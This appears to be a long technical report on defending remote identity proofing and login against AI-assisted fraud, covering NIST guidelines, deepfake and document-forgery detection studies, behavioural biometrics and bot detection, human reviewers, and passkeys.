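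They then used 35 simulated attacks. In six, the phone lay on a table or stood on a mount while another device displayed a face in front of it. In 11, somebody held the phone in front of another screen. The other 18 were genuine recordings whose capture time the researchers had shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds to imitate a mismatch between video and movement. The table gives the results for two of the detectors.

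| | ROCKAD | QUANT 3-NN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary phone, accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Handheld phone, accepted | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Shifted timing, accepted | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Average of the three | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| Genuine captures rejected | 0% | 2.4% |

The averages give each type of attack equal weight. Across all 35 attempts, the second detector accepted about 16, or 46%. The perfect scores for stationary phones come from only six recordings, too few to rule out an actual acceptance rate of nearly 40%.

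None of the 35 was a real injection attack. The first two groups were presentations to a working camera, and the third came from edited timestamps. An attacker who injects video while holding the phone naturally would produce genuine motion, and Rantahalvari and colleagues exclude that case from their claims. The volunteers also took part in only one session, with one model of phone. The results support using motion, which requires no effort from the user, as an extra signal against attacks that leave the phone still, but they don't establish how well it works against injection.

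The same recordings might help at login, where a provider could compare a user's movements with earlier ones. The best classifier reached an equal error rate of 1.07%, the point at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. But it was trained on all 30 people, on the same phone and in the same session. Detectors trained on only ten captures by the account holder accepted 59% to 80% of other people.

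### Spotting the forgery or proving the source

Defences against injection can check for signs that the media is forged, or for evidence that it came from a genuine camera. Better generators weaken the first approach because they leave fewer flaws to find. NIST recommends looking for traces of known AI tools, but this can't help with a tool that nobody has catalogued. Stolen genuine footage already defeats the first approach because it isn't forged.

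Proof of source does not depend on how the face looks, so even a flawless deepfake lacks a valid signature from a camera. However, a flaw in the phone's software or a stolen signing key could let an attacker obtain valid evidence for a false picture. AI that finds software flaws would make such security failures more common. The manufacturer can repair a flaw or withdraw a key, but detection based on visible errors has no similar remedy once generators stop making them.

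The checks on camera behaviour and phone motion fall between these approaches. They examine the video's source, so a more realistic picture doesn't defeat them, but they infer that source without proving it. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues concede that an attacker could falsify the responses their model examines, but argue that the expertise and effort required would probably outweigh the benefit. That argument weakens if AI reduces the expertise and effort needed.

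Proof of source does not stop an attacker from pointing a genuine, unmodified phone at a tablet playing a deepfake. The phone will correctly sign the selfie as coming from its own camera. This is a presentation attack, so the provider also needs a liveness check that recognises screens. The two defences work well together because a better deepfake generator does not let the attacker forge the signature or do without the tablet.

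Many webcams and embedded cameras don't support attestation. The experts in Biometric Update's report consider attestation in a camera's built-in software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A provider that insisted on it would turn away genuine applicants with unsuitable devices. If the provider instead lets the woman in the example continue without attestation because her phone is old, an impostor can claim to have an old phone too. The service is then only as secure as the checks the provider uses in place of attestation.

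## Checking documents, and the people who review them

The woman's selfie proves little unless her driving licence is genuine, because the face matcher compares the selfie with the licence portrait. If the provider accepts a forged licence with her name and an impostor's portrait, the impostor will pass both the liveness check and the face matcher, even when both work correctly. ID.me, an American company that verifies identities for government agencies, warned NIST about such forgeries in its comments on the 2024 draft. It wanted providers to compare each new face with those of people already enrolled, so that one impostor could not open accounts in many names. The final guidelines allow that search but don't require it, and it cannot catch an impostor's first account.

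### What software looks for on a card

Identity cards are easier to check than ordinary photographs because their design is fixed. Genuine licences of one type share a layout, fonts and a background pattern, and their fields have to agree with one another. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, reviewed 53 publications on forged identity documents. The methods they describe use roughly three kinds of evidence:

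| Evidence | What exposes a forgery | What AI changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces of copying | Printing dots, interference patterns from a screen | Little, if the forger shows a printed card to a camera; an injected image has no such traces |
| Traces of editing | Seams, mismatched image noise, a wrong font | Generators leave fewer of them |
| Consistency | Fields that contradict each other, malformed letters | Depends on how well the generator handles text |

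Malformed letters are currently a better sign of AI editing in some countries' documents than in others. In 200 attempts at AI editing, the tools reproduced the script correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A provider can therefore look for malformed letters in Bengali documents, at least until generators improve, but this check is of little use for American licences.

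Detectors often do badly on fakes unlike those in their training data. Two competitions on unfamiliar data produced equal error rates of 11.34% and 21.87%. This is partly because privacy law keeps genuine documents out of public datasets, so researchers mostly train on mock-ups. Models trained on companies' private collections did significantly better.

Das and colleagues also ran their own test of nine publicly available models. They made 140 cards with AI-edited text and portraits, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They gave the models the resulting 560 images, along with 136 images of genuine cards. At their default settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. If adjusted to accept only 1% of the forgeries, every model would have rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards.

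Four photographs of one card are not independent trials. If the 140 cards are treated as the sample, the true figure for the best model lies between about 18% and 32%, still well above NIST's limit. The nine systems tested were research detectors and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and none was a commercial document checker. The result is a good reason not to use a general-purpose model of that generation to check documents, but it is weak evidence about the products that providers buy.

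One online service sold AI-generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000.

### Why one forged card in ten may pass

NIST's guidelines allow automated document checks to accept up to one forged document in ten (a false acceptance rate of 0.1) and reject up to one genuine document in ten (a false rejection rate of 0.1). They give no reason for these limits.

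NIST's 10% limit on error rates appears to come from the first DHS demonstration, which tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS found that performance varied with the issuing state and the phone, and recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update reports that NIST built this recommendation into its guidelines. If so, the limit reflects what good products could do in one test, rather than how much forgery an agency can tolerate. A much stricter limit might have left agencies with almost nothing to buy.

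An impostor with a forged card still has to get past the record checks, the selfie and the code sent to the real owner's phone, so the 10% limit does not mean that one impostor in ten gets an account. But the limit is looser than a comparison with the 7% limit for liveness checks suggests.

The limit for liveness checks applies to each type of attack separately, while the limit for document checks pools all forgeries, so a product can meet it despite failing completely on one kind. A product that accepted all 100 forged cards made with a new AI tool and rejected 900 other forgeries would have a false acceptance rate of exactly 10% and meet the limit. NIST requires independent tests of biometric algorithms but only recommends them for document checks, although providers must publish their document-check results.

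Error rates also depend on what is counted. NIST divides by the number of documents processed. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), written for laboratories that certify these products, defines a transaction as a sequence of attempts. If a product accepted 10% of forgeries on each attempt and allowed three independent attempts, it would accept about 27% of them per transaction.

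### The 2025 document test

Results in the document track of the 2025 DHS rally were worse than those for liveness. Seven systems judged smartphone photographs of genuine and fraudulent American licences. DHS again set a threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The threshold was 10%, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* by Hartley Thompson, chief executive of Microblink, the vendor with the best result.

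Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives error rates for systems 3, 4 and 5. Incode has since identified itself as system 5 and Microblink as system 6, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their exact figures.

| System | Forged documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Result |
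| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% | Met both thresholds |
| 3 | Just under 5.7% | Above the threshold | Too many genuine users rejected |
| 5 (Incode) | 13.79% | 0.6% | Too many forgeries accepted |
| 4 | Above 10% | Above 97% | Failed both |

Of the seven systems, five missed the threshold for forgeries, four missed the one for genuine documents, and six missed at least one. Three must therefore have missed both, and a vendor's choice to favour security over convenience, or the reverse, cannot explain their results.

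System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of forged ones, so its approval was evidence that a document was forged. Microblink's system was about 110 times as likely to accept a genuine card as a forged one. A system that just met NIST's limits would be only nine times as likely to do so.

System 3 was also the only one to miss the threshold for system errors, the rally's measure of reliability. If a system returns no result on difficult cards and the test leaves those cards out, its other error rates make it look more accurate than it is.

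Biometric Update describes the test material as documents from Maryland and California, while Thompson counts more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones. The forgeries came through the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, a law enforcement agency within DHS, so many were plausibly seized from real forgers, though neither account confirms this.

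Neither account mentions AI-made forgeries. Incode says the track tested resistance to injection attacks, but an injected picture can be an ordinary photograph. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS expanded the rally in September 2026 to explicitly target AI-generated identity documents, which suggests that the 2025 results are about conventional forgeries. Microblink's 0.88% may hold up against AI-made cards, but the 2025 results give no evidence either way.

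Applicants also have to pass other checks besides the document check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) describes a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them, but combining checks does reject more genuine users. If their errors are independent, three checks that each accept 90% of genuine users together accept only 73%.

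### Reading a signature instead of a picture

A passport chip or a mobile driving licence (a digital licence held in a phone) lets the provider check a document without judging how it looks. The issuing authority signs the holder's data, including the portrait, with a secret key, and the provider's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the name or swapped the portrait.

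A perfect copy of the data would still pass the signature check, because it has the same signature. Many chips and mobile licences therefore hold a second secret key that is designed never to leave the device. The provider sends a random number, the device signs it with that key, and a copy without the key cannot produce the signature.

| Problem | Judging a picture | Reading a signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
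| Invented or altered document | Depends on visible flaws | The calculation fails |
| Impostor's portrait beside a real person's details | Depends on visible flaws | The calculation fails |
| Copy of a genuine document | Depends on signs of copying | Fails if the device must answer a random number |
| Genuine document in the wrong hands | Left to the selfie or phone code | Left to the selfie, a phone code or the device's own lock |
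| Genuine document issued to an impostor | Not detected | Not detected |
| Stolen signing key | Not relevant | Forgeries pass until the authority withdraws the key |

The second row matters most for AI. A signed portrait gives the face matcher a reference that the impostor cannot replace, so the impostor has to look like the real holder and the liveness check becomes useful again. NIST exempts cryptographic checks from the 10% limits, but they are still open to other attacks. For example, Das and colleagues note that an attacker can relay the answers of a genuine chip elsewhere.

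The United States is moving in this direction. Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service, added mobile driving licences in September 2026 (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*). But an ordinary American plastic licence has no chip, and about half of Americans have no passport. People can get a mobile licence only if their state issues one and they have a suitable phone. NIST lists groups who may need help with proofing, including older people, homeless people, people with limited access to devices, and people displaced by natural disasters. Many of them would struggle to produce signed evidence.

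A provider therefore has to keep another route open, as it does for phones too old for attestation, and an impostor can choose that route. A chip in the woman's passport would not protect her from someone who applied in her name with a forged plastic licence, unless the provider refused weaker evidence from people who could offer better. To do that, the provider would have to know what documents she holds.

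### Agents on video calls

The alternative to software is often a person. An applicant whom the software rejects may get a video call with a trusted referee, and some providers have a proofing agent check applicants by video from the start.

NIST requires providers to train these employees to compare faces and inspect documents. Face-comparison training should include relatives, twins and unrelated people who look alike. Providers must assess the employees, reassess them every year and retrain them where needed. They should also reassess document inspection skills when a significant new threat appears. Agents on video calls must have good image feeds and monitors, and must make random requests of the applicant. NIST also recommends checking the document with software.

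NIST does not set a pass mark for agents. An agent who accepts 40% of forgeries may still comply with the rules if they have had the training and the annual assessment, whereas a document check that accepts 11% does not. The yearly gap between assessments is also a weakness, because an agent may face a year's worth of new video generators in that time unless the provider notices a new threat.

The best evidence about working agents comes from ID.me, which told NIST in 2024 that its agents, without tools to help them, missed more than half of the deepfake video streams that applicants used. It expected the tools to stop working within months. ID.me did not describe how it counted, and it could only count deepfakes that it eventually discovered, so the true miss rate may be higher. It was arguing for mandatory detection software, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of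 its own staff. NIST's final guidelines require providers to analyse video calls for signs of forgery.

### How well people spot fakes

Controlled experiments have had similar results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% interval of 48.9% to 62.1%. The interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so participants may have done no better than chance. The same was true for video, where accuracy was 57.3%. Help such as training with feedback or AI assistance raised accuracy to 65.1%, which was clearly better than chance.

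Most participants in such studies are ordinary people watching recorded clips, whereas an agent can talk to the applicant and ask them to make a movement. That should help the agent, though how much is unknown. But the studies may also overestimate how well agents detect fakes, because participants know that some clips are fake and usually see many of them, while an agent may go weeks without seeing one.

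Even 65% accuracy is of limited use when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 callers use a deepfake and the agent correctly identifies 65% of each group, the agent misses three or four fakes and wrongly suspects about 350 genuine people.

Comparing a living person with a photograph is also hard, even without AI. White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people in front of them with photo cards. The officers accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else, and on a similar task they did no better than students. Accuracy varied greatly between officers, but length of service did not explain the differences. Selecting people who are good at the task may therefore achieve more than training everyone, although NIST's rules focus on training.

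### Impostors who call the help desk

An impostor may not need to pass any of these checks if an employee can hand over access. In 2025 the consumer goods company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, alleging that in 2023 help-desk staff reset login details for a caller who posed as an employee, without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox puts the damage from the resulting attack at $380 million, and Cognizant denies responsibility. The British retailer Marks & Spencer estimated that a 2025 attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit, and its chairman told Parliament that the intruders got in by impersonation.

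Clorox says nobody checked the caller's identity, so the caller had no need of AI. Cloned voices threaten desks that try to recognise callers by voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A familiar voice is therefore poor evidence of identity, and a desk needs another check, such as calling back a number already on file.

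### A second opinion or the same one

Whether a reviewer makes a service safer depends first on which applicants the reviewer sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants submit forged documents, and the software's error rates are exactly at NIST's limits, so it accepts 10% of forgeries and rejects 10% of genuine documents. It accepts one forgery and rejects the other nine, along with 99 genuine documents. If the provider sends only these 108 rejected applicants to a referee, the referee can approve the genuine ones but cannot catch the forgery that the software accepted. A referee who is fooled by half of the forgeries lets in four or five more, which raises the service's false acceptance rate from 10% to about 55%.

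This is an extreme case, since a referee can ask for further evidence and receives a summary of any fraud checks the applicant failed. But it is a reason to treat manual review as a way to help genuine users that also weakens security, and the provider should measure by how much. To catch the forgery that got through, staff would have to review all 892 accepted applicants.

When a person reviews documents the software accepted, the gain depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the software misses 10% of forgeries and the reviewer independently misses half of those, 5% get through. If the reviewer looks for the same visible flaws as the software, a forgery without those flaws fools both, and close to 10% still get through.

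*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) compared people with the leading detection model on video, using 15,016 participants. The two were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes, and people who saw the model's prediction did better than either alone. This supports using software as a second opinion. However, when the model was wrong, its prediction often made people less accurate. An agent should therefore record a judgement before seeing the software's verdict, which adds little work.

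The experiment used videos from several years ago, in which people could still notice things that a model missed. As fakes lose their visible flaws, a person and a program looking at the same picture will more often both be fooled. An agent adds more by seeking evidence outside the picture, such as by calling a number that the provider has already confirmed or asking the office that issued the document. A provider could check how much its agents add by showing them fakes that its software had accepted. NIST requires providers to record how many test fakes the software misses, but not how many of those the agents would catch.

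## Behavioural biometrics and telling people from programs

While an applicant types their details into the enrolment form, the provider's software can record when each key goes down and comes up, how the pointer moves to the next box, and how the phone moves in their hand as they tap. Behavioural biometrics relies on these movements instead of a picture, so a generated face is no use against it.

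### From movements to a score

| Signal | What the software records | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key timing | The moment each key goes down and comes up | How long a key stays down, the gap before the next key |
| Pointer paths | The pointer's position and the time of each movement | Speed, changes of direction, the parts of the screen the person uses |
| Touch | Where, when and how hard a finger meets the glass | Length and curve of a swipe, duration of a tap |
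| Phone motion | Acceleration and rotation | The small jolt that accompanies a tap |

The software reduces these records to numbers. One of the simplest is the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by their average. Gaps of 60, 100 and 240 milliseconds have an average of 133 and a standard deviation of 77, so they score 0.58. A program that presses a key exactly every 100 milliseconds scores 0. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, compared 13,000 sessions of people typing with 5,000 simulated sessions of simple automation. People averaged 0.99 and the automation 0.15.

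Most systems combine many measures. A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new session a score, such as the probability that a person produced it. To recognise a particular user, the software also needs a profile of that user's earlier sessions, and the score measures how well a new session fits it.

### "The same person" and "a person"

Vendors claim that behavioural biometrics can show that the person at the keyboard is the account holder. They also make the weaker claim that it can show that a person, rather than a program, is at the keyboard. These claims need separate evidence.

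In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) trained image-recognition models to tell users apart by their mouse movements. They cut the recordings into blocks of 125 movements, converted each block into an image, and pooled the scores of several blocks because a single one was too unreliable for a decision. Their best method had an equal error rate of 0.59% on one public dataset, about 5% to 6% on two others, and 5.21% and 12.70% on two test sets from a fourth.

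At an equal error rate of 5%, one impostor in 20 gets in. NIST's limit for false matches at login is 500 times lower. A provider could move towards that limit with a stricter threshold, but it would reject many more account holders. The figures also measure only how often the software confuses one user with another, not how often an attacker succeeds by imitating the account holder. A provider can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own users, because the same method did about 20 times better on one test set than on another.

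The second claim looks much stronger, at least against programs that nobody has adapted to look human. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where 56 students and seven AI browsing agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents, which included ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, use a language model to operate a web browser for someone. A classifier using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour reached an F1 score of 0.9994, on a scale where missed cases and false alarms both lower the score and 1 is perfect. Some agents pasted text into a box, and those that typed left less than 10 milliseconds between keys on average.

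The settings a browser reports about itself were less useful, with an F1 score of 0.82, partly because different agents on the same laptop reported the same settings. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

All 56 people were undergraduates at one university, so the classifier had no data on how an 80-year-old, for example, fills in a form. The larger limitation is that the study tested the agents as their makers had shipped them. The score of 0.9994, like a false match rate, therefore describes visitors who make no effort to deceive. The researchers warn that future agents may behave more like people.

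Even a perfect bot detector does little to stop an impostor who types stolen details by hand, because that impostor is a person. Condrey found a similar gap in software that schools might use to check whether students wrote their own essays. The classifiers labelled at least 99.8% of forged typing samples as human. Typing rhythm can show that someone typed a text but not that they composed it, so a student could also pass by copying out an AI-written essay.

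### What NIST asks of it

NIST requires providers to protect enrolment against automated attacks, and lists behavioural analytics as only one way to do so. Its other examples include bot detection products, firewall settings and network traffic analysis, so a provider could comply without timing keystrokes.

NIST lets a relying party monitor a session after login for signs of fraud, using signals such as typing cadence, location, network address and device characteristics. If something looks wrong, NIST recommends making the user log in again, ending the session or alerting support staff. An organisation that monitors sessions must include the monitoring in its privacy risk assessment.

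Keystroke patterns and mouse movements count as biometrics, so a provider that uses them as a login factor must follow the same rules on physical authenticators and false matches that apply to faces, and must offer users a non-biometric alternative. Based on the figures from Li and colleagues, mouse movements would fall far short of the false match requirement.

| Use | Claim | Status | Limit on errors |
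| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment (NIST) | A person, not a program | One possible protection among several | None |
| Login factor (NIST) | The same person | Only with a physical authenticator | False matches at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Monitoring after login (NIST) | Either | Optional | None |
| Payments (EU) | The same person | Can be one of two factors | "Very low probability" of accepting someone else |

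No NIST assurance level depends on behaviour, and NIST's rules on liveness checks at login don't mention typing or movement. Providers must monitor how well their fraud checks work and should have independent testers probe them from time to time. Relying parties must also review those checks periodically. But bot detection has no equivalent of the 7% limit for liveness checks or of the ISO/IEC standard for testing them, so a provider's bot detection could miss nine programs in ten without breaching any numerical limit.

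European payment rules require two independent factors for many payments, and the European Banking Authority accepts typing patterns, or the angle at which someone holds a phone, as one of them. It said so in reply to a consultant who called keystroke dynamics "very unproven" and worried that vendors were using location and device data to make up for its weaknesses. The authority requires the behavioural factor to meet the "very low probability" standard by itself, and allows location and browser data only as an additional measure. Its reply does not give a number for "very low".

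### How often imitations pass

*ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive published test of imitated touch and phone motion. It covers five actions (tapping, scrolling, swiping, pinching and typing) and six detectors. Each detector was given touch data, motion data or both, for a total of 90 combinations. On average, the detectors accepted 77.5% of the synthetic events as human and rejected about 5% of genuine ones.

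Combining signals helped somewhat. Detectors accepted 83.5% of synthetic events when they saw only motion, 77.7% when they saw only touch, and 71.1% when they saw both. If every event were an independent test, ten events in a row would all pass at the last rate only about 3% of the time. But a provider can't turn someone away over one suspicious event. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 40% of genuine sessions would contain at least one among ten events. It has to pool the evidence across the session, and the researchers tried three ways of doing so:

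| Rule for judging a whole session | Synthetic sessions accepted | Genuine sessions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the suspicious events | 63.5% | 4.0% |
| Average all the scores | 51.2% | 5.2% |
| Average the most suspicious third | 50.5% | 5.2% |

These results are worse for defenders than they first appear, because the researchers had trained the detectors on samples of the same attack, which a provider facing it for the first time would not have. The data came from 100 volunteers using a single phone model, the Samsung Galaxy S4, and only 20 of them were in the test group, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 new people on two newer phones. The detectors then accepted between 48.1% and 95.3% of the fake events, depending on the action and the signals, and rejected up to 17.6% of genuine ones.

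The study also assumes an attacker with privileged control of the phone's software, which attestation is meant to detect. It excludes banking and payment apps, where touch and motion are only part of a larger defence. The results therefore undermine behaviour as a standalone test, but don't show that an impostor could complete an IAL2 enrolment.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that bot defences failed to block an adapted agent in 71 of 80 tasks (89%) on protected sites, although this counts only whether the agent could access a page. Detectors trained on older imitations of typing and mouse movement did no better than chance on newer ones. The FP-Agent classifier, nearly perfect against unmodified agents, labelled all 30 of the adapted agent's sessions as human. The pauses between the agent's actions still differed from a person's, and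 defenders can measure that difference.

Puzzles are not a dependable substitute. NIST allows providers to put a bot-detection challenge in front of a login, partly so that an attacker can't lock the real owner out by repeatedly failing to log in. But in work cited in the mobile study, AI solved 60.7% of 2,600 visual puzzles of 26 types.

### What the check is still worth

If 100 of 100,000 sessions were imitations, the best session rule in the mobile study would stop about 50 of them and flag about 5,200 genuine users, so roughly one flagged session in 100 would be an attack. That rate is far too low to justify refusing people, but it can justify a quick extra check, such as another login.

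Bot detection also used to make fraud more expensive, because a fraudster whose programs couldn't pass had to pay people. If an application takes ten minutes to fill in by hand, 10,000 applications take 1,667 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. If a program passes half the time, the fraudster can run it 20,000 times to get 10,000 passes, for little more money. A check that stops half of all imitations therefore adds little to the cost of fraud, unless each failure uses up something scarce. A provider can block a stolen identity or a phone number after a failed attempt, but a wrong decision would then also shut out the identity's real owner.

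Other signals don't depend on how human a session looks. NIST recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long an account has existed, and whether many transactions share a device or network address. Ten thousand applications from a few devices stand out even if the typing in each one looks natural. An attacker can spread them over more devices and addresses, but that adds to the cost of the attack.

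*Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes the same economic aim at Cloudflare. Its newer detector, Precursor, scores behaviour throughout a visit, because imitating a person over many pages should cost more than passing a single check. Precursor made 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 sites and domains. This shows that a defender can apply such a check cheaply, but it doesn't measure the check's accuracy.

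### When the program works for the user

Once the woman has her account, she might ask an AI agent to log in and check whether her payment has arrived. Session monitoring could correctly conclude that the typing isn't hers, and even that no person is typing, although no fraud is taking place. Lee and Elmore report that behaviour often changes from human to automated and back within one visit, as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant, so a site that blocks every program will turn away some customers.

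A site has to recognise AI agents before it can treat them differently. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on sessions by a real AI agent. Three of the models each labelled between 30% and 39% of those sessions as human, and the fourth labelled them all as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the models they retrained identified every agent session in the test.

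That benchmark was probably easier than real traffic. The human sessions came from people solving visual puzzles, while the agent filled in forms, read pages and scrolled, so the detection models may have learned differences between the tasks as well as differences between people and the agent. The agent sessions all came from one AI model using one automation tool. The researchers attribute the signal to that tool rather than to the agent's reasoning, so an agent using different software might not show it.

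Detectors can also mistake people for agents. Akamai, another company that sells bot detection, found that the people its model wrongly flagged tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Many visitors to an agency's website do the same, for example to check a payment date. People who dictate text or use assistive devices may also produce few or unusual keystrokes. Access to a trusted referee at enrolment matters more as such errors become common.

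The "agent" category also doesn't reveal whom the agent works for. A fraudster can use the same commercial agent as the woman, and its typing will look the same. Agents can declare their names, but other programs can use those names too. According to TechRadar's *The invisible traffic problem*, other programs used the name of one Meta agent more than 16 million times in early 2026, and that of ChatGPT's browsing service nearly 8 million times. Under an emerging scheme called Web Bot Auth, agents sign their requests cryptographically, which is much harder to fake. But *FP-Agent* points out that the scheme is voluntary, so a fraudster can simply leave the signature off. Even a valid signature identifies the agent's operator, not necessarily the customer.

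Under NIST's guidelines, an application may hold an access token, a credential that lets it act on a user's behalf, but the relying party must not treat the token alone as a sign that the user is present. The benefits agency could apply the same distinction between permission and presence to agents. It could let the woman's agent look up a payment date but require her to approve a new bank account herself, with the authenticator she registered at enrolment.

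## Logins that rest on cryptographic keys

The authenticator that would approve the woman's new bank account is a secret key stored on her phone. Logging in with that key doesn't depend on how anyone looks, sounds or types, so better imitation doesn't weaken it, though it does weaken many of the checks she passed at enrolment.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of matching cryptographic keys that a device makes for one website, usually under a web standard called WebAuthn. When the woman registers one, her phone creates the pair, keeps the secret key and sends the public key to the provider. When she returns, the login has five steps:

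1. The provider's server sends a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
2. Her browser passes the challenge to the phone's authenticator, together with the site's name, which the browser has verified over the encrypted connection.
3. The authenticator looks for a key made for that name. If it has none, the login stops.
4. She unlocks the key with a PIN, a fingerprint or her face, and the phone checks this itself.
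5. The phone signs the challenge with the secret key, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a challenge of at least 64 bits and a key with at least 112 bits of security strength. Forging a signature should therefore take about 2^112 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about 165 million years, unless somebody found a mathematical shortcut.

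The server receives only a signature, so an attacker can't log in by sending it a perfect deepfake of the woman, a clone of her voice or an imitation of her typing rhythm. Her face matters only in the fourth step, so a fake of it is useful only to someone who already has her phone.

A passkey protects against phishing because it is tied to the real site's name. Suppose a convincing message leads a user to a counterfeit site. If she logs in with a password and a texted code, the counterfeit site can pass both to the real provider while the code is still valid. If she uses a passkey, her phone has no key for the counterfeit site because its name is different. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is or whether AI wrote it, which fits NIST's definition of phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

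An attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name could still get round this protection. Government smartcards prevent this by tying each signature to one encrypted connection.

### What AAL2 and AAL3 require

NIST distinguishes the login levels partly by phishing resistance and three other properties. Replay resistance means an attacker can't reuse a recorded login, because each login answers a new challenge or uses up a code. Authentication intent means the user has to act each time, for example by pressing a button, which makes it harder for malicious software to use the key unnoticed. A non-exportable key never leaves the protected hardware that created it.

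| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Provider must offer it; federal staff must use it | Required |
| Replay resistance | Not required | Required | Required |
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Non-exportable key | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days, recommended | 24 hours, recommended | 12 hours, required |
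| Longest idle time | None set | 1 hour, recommended | 15 minutes, recommended |

A login method can have one of these properties without the others:

| Method | Resists replay | Resists phishing | Non-exportable key | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password alone | No | No | No | AAL1 |
| Password and texted code | Yes | No | No | AAL2 |
| Passkey copied between devices | Yes | Yes | No | AAL2 |
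| Passkey held in a security chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | AAL3 |

Two accounts at AAL2 can therefore have very different protection. A provider that offers passkeys but still accepts texted codes complies with AAL2, but an attacker who can't phish the passkey can try to talk the user into sharing a code. The passkey fully protects the account against phishing only if the provider stops accepting weaker methods for that account.

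NIST also has a category, restricted authenticators, for methods that are losing their strength. Codes sent over the telephone network are currently the only one. A provider that uses them has to warn users of the risk, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

### Synced passkeys

If each passkey existed on only one device, many people who lost their phones would also lose access to their accounts. Phone and software companies therefore offer synced passkeys, which copy the secret key through a cloud service to a person's other devices. NIST (2024) gave agencies guidance on synced passkeys in a supplement to the previous edition of its guidelines, and the current edition accepts them at AAL2. They cannot reach AAL3, which requires a non-exportable key, because syncing exports the key.

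A synced passkey resists phishing as well as any other passkey, but attackers can also target the cloud account that syncs it. NIST requires the sync service to store keys only in encrypted form and to protect access with two factors, equivalent to AAL2. It also recommends encrypting the keys with a secret that the user controls. It warns that an attacker might still reach them through the cloud service's account recovery, which the agency accepting the login doesn't run.

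Some services also let users share passkeys with other people. NIST tells agencies to assume that any member of the public may have shared theirs, since an agency can rarely tell who has access to a key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the key logged in, but that person may not be the one who enrolled.

Agencies could reduce this risk by accepting only devices that supply attestation. NIST advises against requiring attestation for public services, because few consumer products support it and users whose devices don't would probably fall back on methods vulnerable to phishing.

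### Why a face has only a limited part

A face or fingerprint can unlock a passkey but can't replace it. NIST gives five reasons for limiting biometrics at login, four of them about security:

- The false match rate doesn't account for attackers who actively impersonate the user.
- Matching is probabilistic. A signature is either valid or invalid, whereas a face comparison can err in both directions.
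- Users can't easily replace a compromised biometric. Techniques exist for cancelling a stored template and issuing a new one, but few are available.
- Biometrics are not secret. Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on what they touch.

The fifth reason is privacy, especially where a provider stores everyone's biometrics centrally.

AI makes the lack of secrecy more serious because it makes it easier to turn a public photograph into a usable fake. The points about probability and replacement would apply even without deepfakes. Liveness checks help with the secrecy problem, but NIST notes that the provider then has to trust the sensor and software that run them, which are usually on the user's device.

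### Recovering an account

These limits on biometrics work because the user also has a physical authenticator. A user who has lost every authenticator has to get a new one, and NIST calls the replacement process the "weak point in many authentication mechanisms".

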